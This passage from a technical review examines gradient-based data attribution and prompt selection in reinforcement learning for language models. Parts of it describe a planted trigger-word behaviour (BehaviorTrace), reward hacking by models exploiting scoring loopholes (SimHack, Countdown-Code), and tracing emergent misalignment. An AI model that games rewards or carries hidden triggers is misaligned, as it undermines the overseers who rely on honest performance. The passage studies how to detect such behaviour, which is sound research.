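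To measure the error, Zhu and colleagues compared stored and fresh gradients on 50 problems after 200 training steps. The cosine similarity was above 0.6 for 40 of them. But when they used each set of gradients to pick the 10% of other problems most similar to each problem, only 29% of the picks matched. Some of this disagreement comes from sampling noise. The test left out problems that either version of the model always solved or always failed, and stored responses are least useful for those problems.

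If the starting model's responses to a problem were all correct or all incorrect, its stored gradient stays zero for the whole run. Removing such problems left about 19,000 of the 47,000 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A problem that was too hard at the start can therefore never be selected, even after the policy has learned to solve it sometimes.

The opposite error is to keep selecting problems that the policy has mostly learned. Late in training, the top 100 prompts for MATH had an average pass rate of about 53% under the starting model but 87% under the current policy. At a pass rate of 87%, a group of eight rollouts gives no gradient about a third of the time. Cosine similarity contributes to this error because it ignores the gradient's length. If a single logit determines the pass rate $p$, the gradient of $p$ with respect to that logit is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at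 $p=0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p=0.99$, but cosine similarity treats both gradients alike. Eight fresh rollouts would usually show that the policy has learned the problem, since at $p=0.99$ they all succeed 92% of the time.

### GradAlign generates new rollouts in every round

GradAlign has the current policy answer the validation problems and the candidate problems again in every selection round, which lasts ten training steps. It averages the validation gradients, ranks the candidates by cosine similarity to that average, and trains on the top quarter in most experiments. Yang and colleagues tested it on three training pools where pass rates alone are a poor guide:

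| Training pool | Test | GradAlign | Random | Pass rate nearest 50% | Similarity to other training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the problems have random rewards | Competition mathematics | 44.4 | 37.2 | 15.2 | 39.1 |
| 12% of the problems are Countdown puzzles | Countdown | 34.0 | 10.4 | 15.2 | 28.2 |
| Large, unverified web collection | Average of five tests | 47.1 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 |

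In the first pool, a coin flip decided the reward on the corrupted problems. Such a reward has no relation to the response, so the expected gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb E[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]=0.$$

Any alignment with the validation gradient is then due to chance. Corrupted problems made up 18% of GradAlign's first selection, compared with 82% under a rule that picked problems with pass rates near 50%, the rate a coin flip produces. By step 100, the share of corrupted problems in GradAlign's selection had risen to 30%.

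The largest gain was on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a specified result. Countdown problems made up 93% of GradAlign's first selection. But someone who knew the target task could have trained on just the pool's 4,000 Countdown problems, and the study does not include that baseline. On the web collection, where no such shortcut exists, the gain over random selection was 2.1 points.

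Yang and colleagues also trained directly on the validation problems from one mathematics competition. Accuracy on those problems rose, but the gain did not carry over to the test competitions. GradAlign's benefit therefore depends on the training problems it selects as well as on access to validation data.

The scores are noisy. When Yang and colleagues scored the same problems twice with different rollouts, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.30 with 32 rollouts per problem, 0.49 with 128, and 0.79 with 512. Most of the training experiments used 16, for which the correlation would be about 0.18 if the errors are independent.

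A ranking this noisy can still help select a large group of prompts, though any single prompt's score would be a poor guide to its true alignment. If true alignment and the errors are normally distributed, the top quarter of prompts would average about half a standard deviation above the mean in true alignment, compared with 1.3 standard deviations for a perfect ranking.

### Bias, noise and cost

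| | CROPI | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | Starting model, once | Current policy, in every round |
| Bias from drift | Grows as the policy changes | Only what builds up over ten steps |
| Sampling noise | Same stored responses in every phase | New sample in every round |
| Problems with no score | Starting model always right or always wrong | Current policy always right or always wrong |
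| Cost of scoring | 1.2 hours for each 5.2-hour training phase (1.5B model) | About 65% more computation |

CROPI reuses stored responses, so a prompt that looks useful by chance can keep looking useful in every phase, whereas GradAlign draws new rollouts and its errors tend to cancel over several rounds. Yang and colleagues object that reweighting old responses has high variance once the policy has moved away from the one that generated them. This applies mainly to the exact correction, which multiplies the probability ratios of all tokens. CROPI corrects each token separately, which reduces the variance but leaves the bias.

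CROPI's scoring time does not include generating the stored responses. If it stored eight responses per prompt, covering all 47,000 prompts would require generating as many responses as about 370 training steps do. Later runs from the same starting model could reuse them.

GradAlign's 65% depends on an unusual training setup with 128 rollouts per selected problem. In each round, scoring uses about 85,000 responses and training uses about 164,000. With eight training rollouts per problem, as in CROPI's experiments, scoring would use about eight times as many responses as training. GradAlign is therefore most practical when each selected problem gets many rollouts or the pool contains a lot of bad data. CROPI suits cleaner pools and policies that stay close to their starting point. Nobody appears to have compared the two on the same model and data.

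### How training on one problem can hurt another

Both methods average over validation problems, so a prompt can score well overall while making some of them harder to solve. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe this effect for a single update. If the policy trains on response $y$ to problem $x$ with advantage $A$, the log-probability of a response $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by

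$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

A correct $y'$ loses probability if the update rewards a response whose gradient points the opposite way or penalizes a wrong response whose gradient points the same way. The second case could arise when the same method fails on one problem but works on another.

Computing this inner product for many pairs of problems would take a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the changes in log-probability directly. Before training, they sampled four responses to each training problem from the starting model. During GRPO, they tracked how updates affected the correct responses to problems outside the current batch, and found that these responses increasingly lost probability.

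Over the same period, the models became more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given many attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy from 11.6% to 29.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Across three models and four benchmarks, the share of problems solved with many attempts fell in 10 of 12 cases.

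A change in how the model solves problems may explain the result on Minerva. The Qwen models can solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, whereas code worked better on Minerva. As training went on, the model used code less and less, even where code had worked better.

However, the average log-probability of stored solutions can fall even when a problem becomes easier. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, each with probability 0.2, and training changes these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.05. The pass rate rises from 40% to 75%, but the average log-probability falls from −1.61 to −1.68. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger falls in log-probability went with larger falls in many-attempt accuracy. This supports their explanation but does not show which training problems caused the drop in accuracy.

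Other evidence on interference is mixed. *POPE* (2026) reports that adding an unrelated easy problem stalled progress on a hard one, while a closely related easy problem helped slightly. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), training on one problem at a time sometimes suppressed abilities the model had gained earlier. But *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found little conflict between the gradients of correct and incorrect rollouts, either within one problem or across the training batch.

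Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, trains only on problems where the policy's most likely response is wrong, and adds a penalty for forgetting the starting model's responses. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.7% of Minerva problems within 256 attempts and 30.4% on a single attempt. The design does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of choosing harder problems. Still, SELF selects prompts in nearly the opposite way to CROPI, which, late in training, mostly selects problems the policy usually solves.

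The attribution target could account for this difference. Average accuracy gives the same credit for raising a pass rate from 80% to 90% as for raising one from 0% to 10%. If the target is instead the probability of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, its gradient is

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

With $k=8$, the factor in front of $\nabla p$ is 3.8 for a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 and less than a millionth for one with a pass rate of 0.9. A prompt would then score well mainly by helping with problems the policy rarely solves. But a validation problem whose sampled rollouts all fail would contribute nothing to the estimated gradient.

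## Controls that attribution in reinforcement learning must pass

Choosing prompts or rollouts by influence score can improve training even when the scores of individual examples are mostly noise. Identifying which rollouts caused a particular behaviour is harder, because the individual scores have to be right. One way to check them is to plant a behaviour with a known cause and see whether attribution methods find that cause. Nautiyal did this for GRPO and released the test code as BehaviorTrace. The methods found the responsible rollouts at more than four times the chance rate, but a ranking that ignored the behaviour did about as well.

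### A behaviour with a known cause

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". A supervised warm-up (10 examples, 200 steps) introduced the association. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps, with four groups of four rollouts per step. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus reward of 8, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". The rollouts that received this bonus are the known cause.

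To check whether the rollouts identified by attribution caused the behaviour, Nautiyal retrained the model without them and tested it on 20 prompts containing "frobnitz". The share of responses with the trigger word fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three random seeds. Removing an equal number of other rollouts at random did not change the share.

This is good evidence that the bonus mattered, with some reservations. Each test prompt accounts for 0.05, so the smallest drop is only three prompts. The retraining also used an earlier setup in which the bonus lasted for the whole run. On the first seed, the model still produced the word about 65% of the time without the boosted rollouts, so the bonus only strengthened an association that the warm-up had introduced.

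### Why gradient size looks like attribution

The main test ranks all of the run's rollouts. If $n$ rollouts earned the bonus, the measure is the share of the top $n$ that earned it. TRAK, one of the methods tested, combines randomly projected gradients with an approximate curvature correction.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the target | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
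| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn at checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size, no target | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking by gradient size alone beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. The explanation lies in GRPO's advantages. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages add up to the same total whenever the rewards differ at all:

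$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i^2=\begin{cases}G & \text{if the rewards differ}\\ 0 & \text{if they are all equal.}\end{cases}$$

Rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 therefore give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages in a group have a fixed total weight when the group's rewards differ and are zero otherwise, so the size of a step's gradient depends heavily on how many of its groups have unequal rewards. The norms of the log-probability gradients also affect that size, but they don't remove this dependence.

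The bonus can make rewards within a group unequal. If all four responses contain the trigger word and would otherwise earn the same reward, the probability that some but not all of them receive the bonus is $1-2\times(1/2)^4=7/8$. Steps with boosted rollouts therefore tend to have larger gradients, regardless of what the model learns from them. Nautiyal concludes that the methods mostly distinguish steps that trained the model from steps that did not.

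Picking rollouts at random from the first 200 steps would give a precision of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.43 on the three seeds, higher than that of any method in the table.

Within those 200 steps, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. The methods could not have done much better, because Nautiyal had stored one combined gradient per step, which gave all 16 rollouts in a step the same score. Even a perfect ranking of steps would have scored only about 0.11 above chance.

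The known cause is also an imperfect check on attribution scores, because many boosted rollouts may have taught the model almost nothing about the trigger word, and an accurate method should score those near zero. Half of the rollouts were eligible for the bonus, and 47%, 47% and 43% of all rollouts in the early window earned it, so about 94%, 94% and 86% of eligible rollouts contained the word. When all four responses in a group contain it, a coin flip decides which ones earn the bonus. GRPO then makes the responses with the bonus more likely and those without it less likely, and the two effects on the trigger word cancel on average.

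Groups with equal rewards are also common in ordinary training. *MiRL* (2026) trains agents to work in a computer terminal. Every rollout failed in 27.3% of groups on the standard tasks and in 42.9% on a harder selection. If a model finds a way to cheat on a task where honest attempts always fail, the first successful cheat creates a difference in reward within its group, and therefore a gradient. Ranking training steps by gradient size would help locate that step, but it would not show that the model had learned to cheat.

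The confound could be stronger in Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of 6, −2, −2 and −2, eight times as large as those from rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

BehaviorTrace also includes a baseline modelled on Hu and colleagues' one-round method. This baseline scored zero overall, but it covered only a late stretch of the run, after the bonus had ended, so the result does not show how accurate one-round scores are when applied to the right round.

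### What normalized scores can and cannot remove

Cosine similarity is meant to keep large gradients from dominating a ranking. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, showed why this can help. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. These zeros determined how the classifiers treated other zeros, but standard influence methods often ranked them low because the classifiers had learned them so well that their losses and gradients were tiny.

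Their method, GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), divides each gradient by its length before summing over checkpoints. With positive scores meaning that an example raised the target, the formula is

$$I_{\text{GAS}}(z)=-\sum_{t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\frac{\nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)}{\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|\,\|\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)\|}.$$

GAS ranked the zeros far better than the unnormalized methods did. In retraining tests on ordinary photographs, removing the images that the normalized scores ranked highest raised the error on the chosen test image at least as much as removing those that the original scores ranked highest.

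Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, reached a similar correction by asking which example would change the target most for a fixed small change in the model. One version divides the influence score by the size of the parameter change that the example causes:

$$I_{\text{RelatIF}}(z)=\frac{I(z)}{\|H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)\|}.$$

RelatIF lowers the rank of outliers that affect nearly every prediction. Across 10,000 test images, the five highest-ranked training images per test image included 4,869 distinct images under the ordinary influence function and 26,430 under RelatIF. But on a digit classifier, removing RelatIF's top example changed the model only about a tenth as much as removing the influence function's top example. A high RelatIF rank therefore does not imply a large leave-one-out effect, and the same is true of a high rank by cosine score for preference pairs.

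In BehaviorTrace, cosine similarity and the unnormalized inner product gave the same precision to three decimals on every seed. Normalization removes differences in gradient length, but a zero gradient has no direction to compare. Cosine similarity therefore still distinguishes steps that have a gradient from steps that don't, and that distinction accounts for nearly all of the apparent success here.

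### Fluency at a saturated checkpoint

Distinguishing between responses from the same training step requires a gradient for each response. The training logs contained only hashes of the text, so Nautiyal generated new responses from the checkpoint at step 100. Nautiyal then tested whether each method scored responses containing the trigger word above responses to the same prompt without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the method did no better than chance.

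By that checkpoint, between 82% and 93% of responses contained the trigger word. A response without it was unusual for the model, so its average log-probability tended to be low. For example, suppose the model chooses the trigger word 92% of the time at one point in a 25-token response. Choosing something else lowers that token's log-probability from −0.08 to −2.53, and the response's average by about 0.1.

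Average log-probability, which Nautiyal calls fluency, therefore predicts the trigger word well without using gradients. On seed 2 it had an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for GAS with each group's average gradient subtracted. It matched or beat every gradient method at all three checkpoints. As expected, it worked least well at the checkpoint where the trigger word was least common.

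A developer who investigates a behaviour once it is already common will face the same problem. A method can appear to work because it picks out responses typical of the current model, even if it provides no information about how the model learned the behaviour. Earlier checkpoints, where the behaviour is still uncommon, should give a fairer test.

### Results that change between seeds and draws

Nautiyal removed the effect of fluency by linearly regressing each score on fluency within groups and keeping the residuals. The attribution target was the gradient of a sentence containing the trigger word minus the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word in its place. The table gives the resulting AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

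| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction (GAS) | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Direction beat chance on two seeds, and gradient size also beat chance on two, though not the same two. Before running the test, Nautiyal required direction to clearly beat both chance and gradient size, with a confidence interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met this standard. Seed 1 came closest, with an interval 0.152 wide.

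On new responses from the same seed-1 model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is no longer distinguishable from chance. Nautiyal considers this drop the study's most useful finding because most researchers would have stopped after the first set of responses.

The reversal between draws is weaker evidence of instability than it seems. The interval for the first draw implies a standard error of about 0.039. If the second draw was equally precise, the two results are about 1.8 standard errors apart, which can happen by chance. The differences between seeds are harder to attribute to sampling noise, because the results for gradient size on seeds 0 and 1 are about 3.5 standard errors apart. More responses per checkpoint would reduce the variation between draws, but only more training runs can show how much the variation between seeds matters.

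The behaviour itself also varied. With identical settings, the three final models produced the trigger word on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

### Where the token-level signal survives

Scoring the trigger word alone gave more consistent results than scoring whole responses. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the trigger tokens with two targets, one built from the word's occurrences in real responses and the other from the word placed at the start of a reply.

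| Seed | Similarity to the target in real responses | Similarity to the target at the start of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | −0.027 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.295 | −0.111 |

The target has to match the context in which the behaviour occurs. With the wrong context, the similarity was close to zero or negative. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a related example from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. With an added instruction in the training prompts, two models exploited a loophole almost every time, but they almost never did when the test prompts omitted the instruction. A target built from those test prompts would miss the behaviour that training had reinforced.

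Summing gradients over a whole response can hide a token-level signal. Suppose the trigger tokens' gradient has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.23 with the target, while the other tokens' gradient has length 10 and is orthogonal to both. The cosine similarity for the whole response is then $0.23/\sqrt{1+10^2}\approx0.023$.

The positive result needs another control. The model uses the same embedding weights to read a token and to write it, so two gradients for the same rare word may align even if training never rewarded that word. Repeating the comparison with another made-up word would show how much of the similarity comes from these shared weights. A single word is also the easiest case for a token-level method. Sycophancy can spread over a whole response, and nobody has shown that its gradient would concentrate in a few identifiable tokens.

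### A procedure for testing an attribution

Nautiyal ends with a six-part checklist, which the table below covers in the rows from coverage to repetition. The first row is a version of the study's retraining test. The last row tests the method's own selections, which the study did not do.

| Control | What to run | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Retrain without the suspected rollouts, then without an equal number of others with similar gradient sizes | The behaviour falls clearly more in the first case | Both removals have the same effect |
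| Coverage | Compare stored gradients with full ones on a small sample | Inner products agree, and the relevant tokens and parameters are included | The stored gradient omits them |
| Headroom | Calculate chance and the best score that the stored data allow | The gap is larger than the effect of interest | Even a perfect method would barely beat chance |
| Target | Compare the behaviour's tokens with a target built from real responses | The lower confidence limit is above 0.05, Nautiyal's threshold | Similarity is near zero or negative |
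| Gradient size | Rank by size without a target | The attribution method is clearly better | Size does as well or better |
| Fluency | Rank by average log-probability, then adjust the scores for it | The method beats this ranking and stays above chance after adjustment | Its advantage disappears |
| Repetition | Repeat with new training seeds and new responses | The conclusion holds across runs | The conclusion depends on the run |
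| Selection | Retrain without the top-scored rollouts, then without equal numbers chosen by size and at random | The top-scored set has the largest effect on the behaviour | Another set has as large an effect |

The coverage and headroom checks take little compute and should come first, because failing either makes the later results meaningless. An early version of BehaviorTrace stored only the first 65,536 parameters of the model, which covered about 43 rows of the token-embedding table, none of them belonging to the trigger. The corrected version compresses the whole gradient into 65,536 bins, much as OPORP does.

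The cause test also depends on what the researcher removes. BehaviorTrace added a bonus to the reward for some rollouts, so a more precise test would keep those rollouts and remove only the bonus. *D'BEAST* (2026) makes this kind of change for driving agents. It replays a fixed training log exactly, and can remove either a whole update or only the penalty attached to an event. Because the log stays fixed, the method doesn't measure how the removal would change the data the agent collects afterward.

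Testing single examples by retraining takes many runs even in supervised learning. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 examples one at a time from the training data of a small GPT-2 model, with 50 seeds, which required 2,550 runs. Each run with an example removed used the same starting parameters and data order as the full run with the same seed. Sharing seeds helps less in GRPO, so removing groups of rollouts is more practical there, although it does not verify the score of any single rollout.

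### How far the results reach

BehaviorTrace is a preprint by one independent researcher, based on one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one planted word. The gradient-size confound probably applies beyond this setup, because it follows from GRPO's formula. The failure to find individual rollouts is less general. GAS was the only main attribution method the study tested on individual responses with fluency controls, and that test used regenerated responses and one checkpoint per seed. The study did not test a method like RL-IF, which follows a rollout's effects through later updates.

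A made-up word is also an unusual thing to trace, because searching for "QZXBT" and checking the recorded advantages would find nearly all of the boosted rollouts, leaving little for attribution to add. Attribution would be more useful when the cause does not resemble the behaviour, as with the neutral-looking preference pairs that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, but BehaviorTrace includes no such case.

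Other work from 2026 fills only part of the gap. Liu and colleagues checked RL-IF against retraining with newly collected rollouts, but only on small control tasks. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used DPO in its removal tests on OLMo 2 and describes the extension to reinforcement learning from human feedback as untested.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the closest large experiment on reward hacking. It covers 325 GRPO runs in which Qwen3 models could pass programming tasks by exploiting a loophole. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited the loophole. Its simulator learns from past runs how a rewarded hack on one prompt changes the chance of hacking on others. It can then predict the onset for a new order of prompts without training the model.

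The researchers used the simulator to choose four hand-designed prompt orders and tested them with real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orders. One baseline put the prompts most prone to hacking first, so the size of the delay depends partly on the choice of baselines. Across all eight orders, predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79, which suggests that the simulator captures something useful about how hacking spreads.

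They also ranked prompts by how strongly hacks on them spread to other prompts. The example responses from the top three prompts all contained shortcuts or memorized answers, but they report no training run without those prompts. A proper test would compare the effect of removing those prompts with the effects of removing random prompts and of removing the prompts that the starting model hacks most often.

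SimHack also shows how many runs such a test might need. It splits ten runs with the same settings into two sets of five and uses the median onset of hacking in one set to predict the median in the other. Across eight training setups, the average error was 23.5%. A removal that delayed hacking by 10% could easily go unnoticed with five runs per condition.

Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations, has mostly tested attribution in supervised fine-tuning. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses a test that would also suit reinforcement learning. It retrains the model once without the examples predicted to cause the most misalignment and once without those predicted to cause the least. If the ranking is right, the first model should be less misaligned than the second. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that the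 most harmful examples differ between models, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested attribution by adding data instead of removing it. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated internal features that can make a model misaligned. Fine-tuning on the top-ranked documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers reformatted them as answers to prompts. They then had a language model use the documents to write new prompts and answers. Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned responses 10.4% of the time after training on this new data, compared with 4.0% when the source documents were random.

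The random baseline shows that the selected content mattered, but also that rewriting alone produced some of the effect. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational because they did not retrain a model from scratch without the documents. No one appears to have published a test that removes the rollouts an attribution method identifies as causing reward hacking or emergent misalignment in a language model, then repeats the reinforcement learning run.
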